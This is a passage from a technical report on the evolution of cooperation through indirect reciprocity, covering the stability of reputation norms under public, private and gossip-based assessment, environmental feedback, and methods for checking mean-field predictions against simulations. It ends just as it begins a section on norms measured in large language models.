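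When b/c = 3, Scoring has a tipping point at z = 0.354, where all three strategies earn the same payoff whatever the shares of helpers and refusers. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* reports a stable coexistence of helpers and discriminators under this norm, while Morsky and colleagues describe Scoring as leading to a population that always defects. Chance can move a population from the first outcome to the second, because the payoffs don't stop a few refusers from drifting into the coexisting population. Once the refusers' share exceeds about 0.43, a further chance drop in the number of discriminators allows refusers to take over.

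### The invasion test

Tracking every possible mix of strategies is laborious, so most studies test only whether a few people with a different strategy can do better when everyone else follows the same one. The few are called mutants, whether they arise through birth, migration or a change of mind, and the majority are called residents. The test has three steps.

1. Solve for the residents' stationary state as if there were no mutants.
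2. Keep that state fixed, because a rare mutant cannot shift the average, and solve for the mutant's reputation.
3. Calculate both payoffs. If every mutant earns strictly less than the residents, the residents' strategy is evolutionarily stable.

In a population of discriminators under public assessment with b = 3 and c = 1, 96.2% of residents have good reputations under Simple Standing, and each resident earns 0.98 × 2 × 0.962 = 1.885. A lone refuser has a good reputation with probability 0.057 and earns 0.98 × 3 × 0.057 = 0.167. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other norms.

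| Norm | Resident discriminators | Lone refuser | Lone helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.662 | 0.059 | 1.845 |
| Shunning | 0.662 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Simple Standing | 1.885 | 0.167 | 1.847 |
| Stern Judging | 1.885 | 0.167 | 1.741 |

Under Scoring, a helper earns almost three times as much as the residents, because she keeps a good reputation while the residents damage theirs by refusing to help each other. The other three norms pass the test, but Shunning has a cooperation rate of only 0.331, so stability does not imply much cooperation.

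### Conditions under public assessment

A donor who helps gives up some payoff for a better chance of a good reputation. Under a second-order norm, this reputation lasts until the donor's next turn as donor. By then the donor has been a recipient once on average, and discriminators help only good recipients, so a good reputation is worth b.

Write R(G,C) for the chance that a donor who means to help a good recipient comes out good, R(G,D) for the chance after refusing one, and R(B,C) and R(B,D) for the same chances with a bad recipient. (The letters now stand for the recipient's reputation and the donor's intention, whereas earlier they stood for two reputations.) Discriminating is the best policy if helping pays with good recipients and does not pay with bad ones:

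b[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] > c

b[R(B,C) − R(B,D)] < c.

At the running error rates, the difference in the upper condition is ε − e2 = 0.941 under Scoring, Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, so b/c must exceed 1.063. The difference in the lower condition, u − v, is also 0.941 under Scoring, so Scoring can never meet both conditions. It is zero under Shunning and Simple Standing and −0.941 under Stern Judging, so these three meet the lower condition at any b/c.

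Glynatsi and colleagues extend this reasoning to third-order norms at any error rate. Under these norms, a donor's old reputation affects the new one, so the effect of a good reputation can last beyond the person's next turn as donor. They compare the total future payoffs of a person who starts with a good reputation and one who starts with a bad reputation. Both totals grow without limit as more rounds are counted, but the difference Δv, good minus bad, converges to a finite value. The norm is stable if and only if the action rule makes the better choice, with Δv in place of b, for each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputation.

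Staying shows why this matters. In its leading-eight version, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps the old reputation, so

Δv = b/[1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2e2)].

At the error rates in the running example, Δv is 1.04b and the threshold for b/c is 1.022 instead of 1.063. When both error rates are 10 per cent, more recipients are bad and reputations last longer, and the threshold is 1.17 under Staying and 1.39 under Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

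For those two norms the exact condition is

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2e2)(1 − e1)(1 − m)],

where m is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If m is 10 per cent and the other errors stay at 2 per cent, the threshold rises from 1.063 to 1.18. The identical thresholds are surprising, because Stern Judging usually does better than Simple Standing in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the size of the mutants' losses explains this. In the table above, a lone helper loses 0.144 under Stern Judging but only 0.038 under Simple Standing.

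Besides the leading eight, they recover sixteen other deterministic norms that support full cooperation when errors are rare. Under these "secondary sixteen" norms, a bad donor refuses even good recipients and becomes good by doing so. The bad donor avoids the cost of one donation, which lowers the value of a good reputation from b to b − c, so stability requires b > 2c.

Other norms give every strategy the same payoff. Generous Scoring, for example, approves of refusals just often enough that helping neither raises nor lowers a player's payoff. With b/c = 3 and an assessment error of 2 per cent, the norm approves of 65 per cent of refusals. Discriminators gain nothing by switching strategies under such a norm, but other strategies can still replace them by chance.

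These conditions all apply to the donation game, and some norms that are stable there fail in other games. Peña and colleagues ran the invasion test on snowdrift games, in which helping is the best reply to a partner who refuses, and on stag hunts, in which each player does best by matching the other. In stag hunts, unconditional helpers can invade four of the leading eight, including Simple Standing and Staying. In some snowdrift games, discriminators under Stern Judging can be invaded by a rival that cooperates whenever its own reputation is bad. As errors vanish, the only highly cooperative systems that are stable in every game combine this contrite behaviour with a norm that approves of exactly the actions the strategy prescribes. There are 256 such systems, and L2 is the only one among the leading eight.

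### Why independent opinions undermine discrimination

The public conditions assume that Ben knows how observers see Dan when deciding whether to help Dan. With solitary observation, Ben cannot infer Carla's opinion of Dan from his own. Murase and Hilbe prove that no discriminating strategy can be strictly stable in this case.

Suppose that a mutant means to help residents with overall probability p, by whatever rule. Carla sees Dan as good with probability g regardless of what the mutant thinks of him, so only p affects the mutant's average reputation. Each increase in p raises the chance of a good reputation by a constant amount, and the mutant's payoff among discriminators is

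π(p) = π(0) + (1 − e1) p {b[g(ε − e2) + (1 − g)(u − v)] − c}.

This is a straight line in p, so the best choice is to help everyone if it slopes upwards and nobody if it slopes downwards. Discriminators help with probability g, which lies between 0 and 1, so one of these two extremes beats them unless the line is flat. In that case, which occurs under Generous Scoring, every strategy earns the same.

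Under Simple Standing with b = 3 and c = 1, the private good fraction is 0.833. Residents earn 1.633, a lone refuser 0.529 and a lone helper 1.854. Helpers can invade when b/c is above 1.28, and refusers when it is below. Under Stern Judging, g is one half and the two terms in the square brackets cancel, so helping does not improve a player's reputation and refusers win at any b/c. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) likewise finds that the only stable outcome of Stern Judging with private assessment is a population of refusers, in which everyone earns zero.

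Finer distinctions between reputations do not solve the problem. Murase and Hilbe extend the proof to any number of reputation levels and check it in simulations with three. They also show that discriminators cannot keep out mutants who help at random, as often as the residents do on average. To an observer with independent opinions, mutants and residents behave identically. Both earn the same payoff however common the mutants become, so the mutants can spread by chance.

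### Mixtures can still cooperate

This proof covers one resident strategy and one mutant at a time, so it does not rule out a stable mixture of several strategies. Murase and Hilbe cite earlier work in which helpers and discriminators coexist under Simple Standing and together prevent refusers from invading.

The equations for private opinions locate this mixture. Without refusers, helpers and discriminators earn the same when

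b z(ε − e2)(g − g2) = c(1 − g).

The left side is the help that discriminators lose because some observers disapprove of their refusals, and the right side is the cost they save by refusing. With b/c = 3 and the running error rates, the solution is 62 per cent helpers and 38 per cent discriminators. If either strategy becomes more common than this, it earns less than the other. The good fraction is 0.943 and the cooperation rate is 0.959, higher than the 0.942 in a population of only discriminators with public reputations.

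However, a rare refuser earns 1.907, only slightly less than the residents' 1.917. People who help at random earn a payoff between those of refusers and helpers, so they cannot invade either, but they would disappear very slowly. Whether the mixture can resist people who judge by other norms is still an open question.

### Stability when opinions partly agree

If Ben's opinion of Dan is some guide to Carla's, discrimination can pay again. Murase and Hilbe need only two numbers to test this, the good fraction g and the agreement g2. In this report's notation, their conditions for discriminators to be stable are

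g2[b(ε − e2) − c] + (g − g2)[b(u − v) − c] > 0

(g − g2)[b(ε − e2) − c] + (1 − 2g + g2)[b(u − v) − c] < 0.

The upper line is the gain from helping recipients whom the donor sees as good. The observer also sees the recipient as good in a share g2 of encounters, and sees the recipient as bad in a share g − g2. The lower line is the gain from helping recipients whom the donor sees as bad. If opinions are independent, the two lines always have the same sign, which restores the impossibility result.

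With the values of g and g2 from earlier sections, the conditions give the ranges of b/c in which a population of discriminators is stable.

| Norm | Public assessment | Everyone watches each act | One observer per act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | never | never | never |
| Shunning | above 1.06 | 51.1 to 52.1 | never |
| Simple Standing | above 1.06 | 1.09 to 2.85 | never |
| Stern Judging | above 1.06 | never | never |

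Simple Standing has an upper limit on b because Ben can lose Carla's good opinion by refusing to help someone, even when he considers the refusal justified. If b is large, he does better to avoid that loss by helping everyone.

The upper limit on b/c depends on which errors are common. When errors are rare and everyone watches, a donor sees the recipient as bad in a share e1 + 2e2 of encounters. In a share e2 of encounters, the donor sees the recipient as bad but the observer does not. Helping everyone therefore costs an extra c(e1 + 2e2) and gains be2, so unconditional helpers invade if b/c exceeds about 2 + e1/e2. Without action errors (e1 = 0), the stable range is 1 to 2, as Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found in their study of the leading eight. Failed donations widen this range because everyone sees them and agrees that the donor is bad, so others can later refuse to help that donor without losing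 their good reputation.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also considered mutants who judge by a different norm, a case the conditions above do not cover. With action errors set to zero, only three of the 16 second-order norms could resist invasion by all the others: Simple Standing, Shunning and the norm of judging everyone bad. Mutants who judge everyone good invaded Simple Standing above its upper limit, and mutants who judge by Scoring invaded it below its lower limit.

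A norm between Simple Standing and Stern Judging can do better than either. Murase and Hilbe varied the chance that observers approve of a donor who helps a bad recipient, from 0 under Stern Judging to 1 under Simple Standing. When everyone in a population of 100 observed each act, a chance of one half was enough to raise the fraction of good reputations to about 0.9, while the occasional disapproval kept unconditional helpers from spreading. The stable range of b/c shrank when fewer people saw each act, and it vanished with one observer.

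### How much gossip makes Stern Judging stable?

Under Stern Judging, helpers are never a threat, and discriminators resist refusers if

b/c > 1/[(ε − e2)(2h_G − 1)],

where h_G = g2/g measures agreement, as before. Independent opinions have h_G = 0.5, which makes the required b/c infinite. Gossip raises h_G, so for each value of b/c there is a minimum amount τ*. Kawakatsu and colleagues first calculated it, and Murase and Hilbe recover the same value from the conditions above. With no action errors, it follows in two steps.

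1. At the threshold, the good fraction is g = (1 − e2)/[2(1 − e2) − c/b].
2. The gossip needed to reach that value is τ* = log[2(1 − 2e2) g(1 − g)/(1 − g − e2)].

With an assessment error of 2 per cent and b/c = 2, g is 0.671 and τ* is 0.32. In a population of 100, this means each person consults peers roughly 32 times about each of the others between private observations. If donations also fail 2 per cent of the time, τ* rises to 0.34. With b/c = 5 and no action errors, τ* is 0.11.

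The smaller amount of gossip is enough for stability but not for much cooperation. At b/c = 5 and τ = 0.11, the good fraction is only 0.557, so people help in 56 per cent of encounters. More valuable help gives people an incentive to discriminate even when reputations are barely informative, but they have to gossip more to raise cooperation further.

Murase and Hilbe suggest that the need for agreement may limit the size of groups that can cooperate through reputation alone, since opinions are harder to align in large groups. Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that gossip takes no effort, but people might leave the work of spreading opinions to others.

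### When payoffs depend on the environment

So far b and c have been constants. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, the shared resource that responds to cooperation also changes the payoffs. Its state n lies between 0 (depleted) and 1 (abundant). Helping costs nc and refusing costs (1 − n)c, so n = 1 is the ordinary donation game. When n is close to 0, further selfishness is what hurts. The resource changes according to

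dn/dt = ηn(1 − n)[θf − (1 − f)],

where f is the cooperation rate, η sets the speed of environmental change and θ the strength of recovery. Reputations still settle first, and then strategies and the environment change together.

With public assessment, the share of discriminators needed to out-earn refusers becomes

z > (2n − 1)c/[b(ε − e2)].

For b/c = 3, this threshold is 0.354 when the resource is abundant and 0.177 when n is 0.75. When n is one half or less, discriminators earn more than refusers at any share. A population of refusers depletes the resource until discriminators can spread. Cooperation then rises and the resource recovers. By then the share of discriminators is well above 0.354, so refusers cannot return.

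Under Stern Judging with b/c = 3 and θ = 3, discriminators prevailed in the model from every starting mix, although refusers would have prevailed from some of those mixes if the environment had stayed abundant. Simulations of finite populations gave the same result. But if b/c is 1.01, even a population made up entirely of discriminators cannot resist refusers in an abundant environment. Refusers then invade after each recovery, and the population cycles.

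Shunning can also produce cycles, for a different reason. Discriminators earn more than helpers when n is above one half and less when it is below. With θ = 0.5, the resource recovers only if the cooperation rate exceeds two thirds. Helpers can raise cooperation above that level, but discriminators replace them as the resource recovers, and cooperation falls below two thirds again. Under Simple Standing, the payoffs of helpers and discriminators rank the same way, but discriminators keep cooperation above two thirds even without helpers, so the resource stays abundant.

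### When reputations are too slow

In the environmental model, η mostly affects how long the system takes to settle. How fast reputations change relative to strategies can matter more, because the replicator equation uses the payoffs people earn after their reputations have adjusted.

Under Simple Standing with public assessment and b/c = 3, a discriminator who starts refusing everyone initially keeps a reputation of 0.962 and earns 2.83 per unit of time, compared with the residents' 1.885. As observers learn of the refusals, the refuser's reputation falls towards 0.057 and the payoff towards 0.167. The refuser's total earnings stay ahead of the residents' for 0.95 units of time, roughly until the first turn as donor. If people compare earnings over a shorter period, refusing looks profitable and may spread even though discriminators are stable under the invasion test.

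Reputations take much longer to settle under some norms than under others. Among discriminators, a disturbance halves in 0.68 units of time under Simple Standing, but takes 11.7 under Scoring and about 35 under the abstaining version of Staying with private opinions. The two-speed calculation is reliable only if the shares of strategies barely change over several of these half-lives. If people reconsider their behaviour after every few encounters, the shares change too quickly for the calculation under the slower norms, and the reputation and replicator equations have to be solved together.

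Separation of time scales is also doubtful if reputations have more than one stable state for the same mix of strategies, as can happen under third-order norms. The payoffs then depend on which state the population is in, which depends on its history. A slow change in strategies can remove that state, causing reputations to jump to another and every payoff to change at once.

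## Checking the prediction and recognising when it fails

A simulation tracks every encounter and opinion individually, so it can test a calculated reputation without relying on the averaging used in the equations. If the two results disagree, the equations may not suit the case, or the simulation may be too short, too small or incorrectly coded.

### How to run the simulation

Murase and Hilbe give pseudocode for several kinds of assessment. The core is the same in most of them.

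1. Set up the image matrix and fill it with starting opinions.
2. Draw a donor at random, then a recipient from the other N − 1 people.
3. Look up the donor's opinion of the recipient and apply the donor's strategy. An intended donation fails with probability e1.
4. Judge the donor by the social norm, with assessment errors, and write the new opinions into the donor's column.
5. Repeat until reputations have settled, and discard everything up to that point.
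6. Run many more rounds and record both the opinions and the acts of help.

Step 4 depends on who is watching. Under public assessment, the program draws one verdict and copies it into the whole column. Under solitary observation, it picks one observer other than the donor and the recipient, and changes a single entry. When many people watch, each person except the donor sees the act with probability q. Each witness then consults their own opinion of the recipient and makes their own errors. If the program draws one assessment error for all the witnesses, it will produce too much agreement.

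Simulating gossip requires a different loop. Everyone plays with everyone else, and the program works out all the new opinions from the old matrix before overwriting it. Murase and Hilbe's program then copies single opinions from one person to another τN³/2 times, or 500,000 times for 100 people and τ = 1.

To measure the result, calculate each person's goodness, leaving out their opinion of themselves. The mean over all people is g. If V is the variance of goodness, the earlier formula for g2, with its correction for a finite population, becomes

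g2 = g² + [(N − 1)V − g(1 − g)]/(N − 2).

The second term is the agreement beyond chance. Under public assessment everyone's goodness is 0 or 1, so V = g(1 − g) and the formula gives g2 = g.

Counting acts of help directly provides another check. In a population of discriminators, the frequency of help should equal (1 − e1)g. If g matches the prediction but the frequency of help does not, the mistake is probably in the action rule or in how the program picks partners.

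### How long is long enough?

Murase and Hilbe simulated 100 people with an assessment error of 2 per cent. They discarded the first 100,000 rounds and measured over the next 1,000,000. The number of rounds in a unit of time depends on the kind of assessment. Under public assessment, a unit is 100 rounds, so they discarded 1,000 units and measured over 10,000. Under solitary observation, a unit is 9,900 rounds, so the same two periods last about 10 and 101 units.

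Ten units are enough for Simple Standing with private opinions, where a small disturbance shrinks to 2 per cent of its size in that time. They are too few for Scoring if everyone starts out good. At the running error rates, the good fraction would still be 0.70 when measurement began, and its average over the whole measurement would be 0.40 instead of 0.338. The problem can't be detected from that average alone, but the average over the first half of the measurement would be clearly higher than over the second.

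A simulation can test the invasion calculation too. Murase and Hilbe placed one mutant among 99 residents under solitary observation and recorded how often each side helped the other. Some mutants helped at random with a fixed probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and others followed rules based on reputation. For all four resident norms they tested, the residents' rate of helping the mutant was a linear function of the mutant's rate of helping, as the theory predicts, whatever rule the mutant followed. The line is flat under Stern Judging, because helping doesn't improve a player's reputation there.

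### How much a finite population fluctuates

Even a correct simulation fluctuates around g*. The size of the fluctuations follows from the probabilities that a donor's reputation flips. This holds, for example, under public assessment with a norm that ignores the donor's earlier reputation.

1. In the stationary state, a round turns a bad donor good with probability (1 − g)F(g) and a good donor bad with probability g(1 − F(g)). Since F(g) = g there, both equal g(1 − g).
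2. Each flip moves g by 1/N, and a unit of time contains N rounds. Random flips therefore add variance to g at the rate 2g(1 − g)/N.
3. The pull back towards g* shrinks deviations at the rate 1 − F′, so it removes variance at twice that rate.
4. The variance stops changing when gains and losses balance, which gives

variance of g = g(1 − g)/[N(1 − F′)].

If people's reputations were independent, the variance would be g(1 − g)/N. The extra factor, 1/(1 − F′), is the average length of the chain of bad reputations that one mistake starts. Under Scoring, this average is 16.9.

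For 100 people at the running error rates, the formula gives these standard deviations.

| Case | Good fraction | Recovery rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing or Stern Judging, public | 0.962 | 1.019 | 0.019 |
| Scoring or Shunning, public | 0.338 | 0.059 | 0.194 |
| Scoring, public, with 20% helpers and 10% refusers | 0.610 | 0.341 | 0.072 |
| Scoring, one private observer per act | 0.338 | 0.059 | 0.020 |

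Under Simple Standing, a snapshot of the population nearly always shows between 92 and 100 good people. Under Scoring, about 9 per cent of snapshots show more than 60 good people and about 7 per cent show fewer than 10. Somebody who runs Scoring once and finds 62 good people could easily conclude that the equation is wrong. Reducing the standard deviation under Scoring to 0.02 would take a population of about 9,400.

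When the population mixes the three strategies, each has its own good fraction, so the average of g(1 − g) over the strategies replaces the single value. Helpers and refusers reduce the fluctuations because they interrupt the chains. With one private observer per act, the 9,900 entries of the image matrix change one at a time, so N(N − 1) replaces N and the fluctuations are a tenth as large. If everyone observes each act, whole columns change together again and the standard deviation returns to about 0.19.

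The formula is an approximation for large N. When F is linear, the exact denominator is N(1 − F′) + F′, which lowers the value for Scoring among 100 people from 0.194 to 0.181. Under third-order norms, a donor's old reputation affects the new one, so the chance of a flip is no longer g(1 − g). The numerator becomes g times the probability that a good donor loses their good reputation in a round.

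### Comparing an average with the prediction

Averaging over time reduces the noise, but successive snapshots resemble each other, so a long run contains fewer independent measurements than it seems to. For an average over T units of time, the standard error is roughly

standard deviation × √(2/[(1 − F′)T]),

provided that T is much longer than the recovery time 1/(1 − F′). Ten thousand rounds among 100 people are 100 units under public assessment. The standard error is then 0.003 for Simple Standing and about 0.1 for Scoring. With the million rounds of Murase and Hilbe it falls to about 0.01 for Scoring, which is enough to tell 0.338 from 0.5.

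A measured value within two standard errors of the prediction gives no reason to doubt the equation. If the gap is larger, it helps to repeat the simulation with four times as many people, which should halve the fluctuations. A gap that stays the same size in a larger population and a longer run has some other cause.

### When the equation has more than one answer

The donation game has only one stationary state when everyone uses the same rule and some assessment errors occur. Games played in larger groups can have several, and the one a simulation reaches then depends on where it starts.

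In the three-player public goods game of Wei and colleagues, contributions to the common pool grow by a fixed factor, and all the players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. An observer judges each player by the player's action, the player's own reputation and the number of good co-players. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 pairings of a norm with a strategy. The 128 most robust pairings share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both co-players are good, and a good player refuses to contribute if exactly one co-player is bad.

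Write R(X,k) for the chance that a player with reputation X and k good co-players ends the round good. Both co-players are good with probability g², exactly one is good with probability 2g(1 − g), and neither is with probability (1 − g)². The rate of change is therefore

dg/dt = g[g²R(G,2) + 2g(1 − g)R(G,1) + (1 − g)²R(G,0)] + (1 − g)[g²R(B,2) + 2g(1 − g)R(B,1) + (1 − g)²R(B,0)] − g.

The right-hand side is cubic in g. Assessment errors make it positive at g = 0 and negative at g = 1, as in the donation game. With these signs, a quadratic crosses zero only once between 0 and 1, but a cubic can cross it three times. When there are three crossings, the outer two are stable and the middle one is a tipping point. With n players the highest power is gⁿ, and Wei and colleagues also found two stable states with four players.

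Twelve of the 128 pairings can behave like this. Under one of the strictest, a bad player who meets even one bad co-player gets a bad verdict whatever he does, so he can recover only in a group with two good people. A good player who refuses to contribute because a co-player is bad stays good. Let eG be the chance that an observer mistakenly records "good" and eB the chance of the opposite mistake. With A = (1 − e1)(1 − eB) + e1eG, the equation becomes

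dg/dt = Ag² + (1 − g²)[(1 − eB)g + eG(1 − g)] − g.

Wei and colleagues used eG = 0.0001 and eB = 0.05 in their main example of this behaviour. For these values, the equation has the following solutions.

| Chance that a contribution fails, e1 | Good state | Tipping point | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.923 | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| 0.30 | 0.614 | 0.084 | 0.002 |
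| 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.148 | 0.002 |
| 0.55 | none | none | 0.002 |

The bad state persists because recovery needs two good co-players at once. If 3 per cent of people are good, a bad player meets two of them in about one round in 1,100. Each good player has at least a 5 per cent chance per round of losing their good reputation by mistake, so the few good reputations disappear faster than new ones form.

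### Hysteresis

If the failure rate e1 rises slowly from zero in a population that starts in the good state, the good fraction declines smoothly until e1 reaches about 0.54. The good state and the tipping point then merge and vanish, and the good fraction drops from about 0.23 to 0.002. Lowering e1 again does not undo the collapse, an effect called hysteresis. Even when contributions never fail, the population would need more than 5 per cent good people to recover, and it has 0.2 per cent.

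Some of the twelve norms are more forgiving, in that a bad player can also regain a good reputation by contributing when exactly one co-player is good. If such a norm assigns a good player a bad reputation whenever both co-players are bad, two stable states exist only while the failure rate e1 is between about 0.48 and 0.51. The population collapses when e1 rises above this range and recovers once e1 falls below it.

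Undeserved bad verdicts reduce the share of good reputations, while undeserved good verdicts increase it. In the example that Wei and colleagues studied in detail, only one stable state remained when eB was no more than about 20 times eG. Equal error rates fall within that range, so a study that tests only those would miss the tipping point. With both errors at 2 per cent, as in the running example, a population in which everyone starts with a bad reputation recovers.

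### How to find a second stable state

When there is only one equation, calculating F(g) − g at many values of g between 0 and 1 shows where its sign changes. The population settles wherever the sign changes from positive to negative as g increases. A solver that starts from one guess finds only one root, which may be the tipping point, where no simulation will stay.

When there are too many variables for that, you can run two simulations, one starting with everyone good and the other with everyone bad. If both end at the same level, a second stable state is unlikely, though starts in between could still lead to a different level. If they end at different levels, the population may have two stable states, or it may have one and approach it slowly. Under Scoring, runs from the two extremes are still 0.55 apart after ten units of time, although the equation has only one solution. Running the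 simulations for longer shows which is true, because runs that are slowly approaching the same state keep moving towards each other.

Bisection can locate a tipping point. It begins with the two extreme starting values and repeatedly halves the interval in which the outcome changes. A test for hysteresis raises an error rate in small steps, starting each run from the final state of the previous one, and then lowers it the same way. The upward and downward curves differ where there are two stable states. They also differ if each step is too short for reputations to settle, but longer steps narrow that gap.

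When opinions are private, very different image matrices can have the same fraction of good opinions, g. For example, half of all opinions may be good because people judge at random, or because two camps each approve only of their own members. The starting matrices should therefore vary in how much people agree as well as in g.

The average over a very long simulation can hide two stable states. Murase and Hilbe note that assessment errors give a finite population a unique long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the start. This is consistent with the results of Wei and colleagues, who assume an infinite population. In a finite population, chance eventually carries reputations across the tipping point, so a very long run spends some time near each stable state. The time average falls between the two, at a level where the population is rarely found, but a histogram of g shows two peaks.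 Crossings are rarer in a larger population. At e1 = 0.02 in the example above, the tipping point corresponds to five or six good people out of 100 but to about 550 out of 10,000.

### Observers who reason about errors

In the Bayesian model of Morsky and colleagues, where observers allow for errors, someone who sees a donor help a good recipient judges the donor good with probability

εg/[εg + e2(1 − g)].

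The numerator is the chance that the donor is good and looks helpful, and the denominator is the chance that any donor looks helpful. If 80 per cent of people are good, then under Scoring, at the running error rates, an observer who sees help judges the donor good with probability 0.995. After a refusal, the probability is 0.138, because the donor may have meant to help. The ordinary model would give 0.02 for a refusal.

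When observers reason this way, nothing pulls reputations back to a particular level. In a population of discriminators who follow Scoring, observers see help in 77.3 per cent of encounters and refusals in 22.7 per cent. The share of good verdicts is 0.773 × 0.995 + 0.227 × 0.138 = 0.8, the same as before. This happens at every value of g, because Bayesian beliefs on average equal the beliefs people started with. F(g) − g and 1 − F′ are therefore zero everywhere, and the formula for the variance has no finite value. In a simulation, reputations will wander until nearly everyone is good or nearly everyone is bad. They drift upwards if all observers slightly overestimate how many people are good, and downwards if all observers slightly underestimate it.

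If a few people use strategies other than discrimination, the equations again predict a single value for the good fraction, g. Reputations stop changing when the share of donors who mean to help equals the share whom observers expect to be good, or x + zg = g. With 20 per cent helpers (x), 10 per cent refusers and 70 per cent discriminators (z), this gives g = 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 at any error rate. Without helpers, the good fraction falls to zero, as Morsky and colleagues also report.

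Under the Staying norm with private opinions, any level of reputation is stationary when everyone is a discriminator, so the level depends on how the population reached that point. Chance should also move a finite population along this line of stationary states, possibly into a region where different strategies spread. There is no single predicted level of cooperation in such cases, and averaging over many runs would hide this.

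Bayesian reasoning doesn't generally help people cooperate. Morsky and colleagues compared it with face-value judgement over many starting mixes of strategies at b/c = 3. Bayesian reasoning raised average cooperation under Scoring and mostly lowered it under the other norms when opinions were public. Magubane (2024), in *Theoretical biologists test two modes of social reasoning and find surprising truths*, reports that Morsky had expected the opposite, because observers who allow for errors should judge more accurately.

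Neel Pandula, Erol Akçay and Morsky then modelled observers who look for the most plausible explanation of what they saw. For example, if a villager with a bad reputation appears to help a good one, the observer may doubt the reputations or the observation. The model combines such evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets observers withhold full belief from any explanation until the evidence is strong. According to Magubane, this less demanding reasoning supported cooperation better than Bayesian reasoning when assessment was public.

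But Morsky and colleagues point out that reputations in this model settle only for some parameter values, and that its equations contain ratios of polynomials instead of the simple polynomials of the five standard norms. A successful check at one pair of error rates is therefore weak evidence of convergence at another. Each set of parameters needs its own stability test, and a plot of g over time is more informative than its average, because the average exists even if g never settles.

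### Groups that share information

All these equations also assume that any two people are equally likely to meet and that no set of people shares opinions more than another. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, changed both assumptions. They divided a large population of discriminators into M equal groups. Each group has its own observer, whose opinions all its members adopt, and the observers make errors independently. A donor meets someone from the same group with probability θ. Everyone follows the same norm and ignores group membership.

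Assessment is public within each group, but two groups can disagree about Dan, and then about Ben because he refused Dan, just as two individuals with private opinions can.

Nakamura and Masuda use one equation for how people look to their own group and another for how they look to other groups. The second contains products of the two fractions of people seen as good, which assumes that different groups' opinions of the same person are independent. With assessment errors of probability μ and no action errors, the stationary values are as follows. Those for Simple Standing hold when μ is small.

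| Norm | Good in the eyes of own group | Good in the eyes of another group | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 1 − μ | 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ | 1 − μ/θ |
| Stern Judging | 1 − μ | 1/2 | (1 + θ)/2 − μθ |

In an example with ten groups, an error rate of 1 per cent, and θ = 0.6, people under Stern Judging help members of their own group 99 per cent of the time and outsiders 50 per cent of the time, and the overall cooperation rate is 0.794. Under Simple Standing, the two rates are 99 and 97 per cent, and the overall rate is 0.983.

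The average over the whole image matrix gives a misleading prediction of cooperation under Stern Judging. Only a tenth of the opinions in the matrix are about members of the observer's own group, so g = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.549. This is 0.245 below the cooperation rate, because six out of ten encounters take place within a group, where opinions are much better. The average opinion equals the cooperation rate only when θ = 1/M, so that people meet without regard to groups. Even then, a model with one public opinion would wrongly predict 0.99.

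Nakamura and Masuda compared their formulas with simulations of 1,000 people in two or ten groups. They ran each simulation for 100,000 rounds, or 100 units of time, and averaged the final state of 100 runs. The simulated levels of cooperation and bias towards one's own group were close to those the formulas predicted. When they let donations fail 1 or 10 per cent of the time, cooperation and bias both fell, but the pattern was the same.

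Groups also change which norms can last. With ten groups and θ = 0.6, discriminators who follow Stern Judging resist invasion by helpers and refusers if b/c is above 1.64. Under Simple Standing, they resist only if b/c is between 1 and 2.5. If everyone shared one opinion of each person, discriminators would resist under either norm whenever b/c is above 1 and errors are rare.

### Neighbours and networks

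The mean-field prediction can also fail when people meet only their neighbours. It still holds if everyone is a discriminator with the same number of neighbours, assessment is public and the norm ignores the donor's earlier reputation. The probability that a donor is judged good is then linear in the recipient's reputation, and each person is equally likely to be the recipient, so the population average obeys dg/dt = F(g) − g even if bad reputations cluster in some neighbourhoods.

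The average equation fails when a verdict depends on two reputations or opinions at once, as under third-order norms or private assessment. It then contains products such as g(1 − g), which are valid only if the two values are independent, but neighbours' reputations are not independent.

The prediction also fails when people with the same strategy live close together. Take the mix of 20 per cent helpers, 10 per cent refusers and 70 per cent discriminators under Simple Standing, and suppose the refusers live in a separate village and meet only each other. Half of them have a good reputation, since they keep refusing people who look bad. Among everyone else, 96.2 per cent are good. The actual cooperation rate is 0.98 × (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.962) = 0.856, whereas the equations for random mixing predict 0.800. Using the measured average reputation, 0.915, still gives only 0.824. The calculation should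 instead use the share of good people among those whom discriminators meet.

A simulation can measure that share directly and compare it with g. A second run can draw partners at random from the whole population, with everything else unchanged. If the discrepancy disappears, the pattern of meetings caused it. If it remains, the next step is to split the image matrix by group and check whether people know each other's reputations better within groups than between them.

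The table lists common discrepancies and how to investigate them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same settings give different results | Random fluctuations | Use four times as many people; the spread should halve |
| The second half of a run has a different average from the first | Slow recovery | Discard more rounds and compare the halves again |
| Agreement is too high under solitary observation | Witnesses share an act or an error | Check that each round changes only one entry |
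| Starts from all good and all bad end at different levels | Two stable states, or slow recovery | Run longer and look for several roots |
| The average lies between two predicted states | Jumps across a tipping point | Plot a histogram of g |
| g wanders and never returns to one level | A line of stationary states | Check whether F(g) − g is zero over a range |
| g is correct but the rate of helping is not | Non-random meetings, or an error in the action rule | Measure how donors see the recipients they actually meet |

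## Predicting cooperation from norms measured in language models

The calculations so far have taken the social norm as given. A norm can also be measured by showing observers many encounters and recording how often they call the donor good. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this with 21 large language models in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, then calculated how much people would cooperate if everyone adopted a given model's verdicts.

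### Four probabilities from 43,200 prompts

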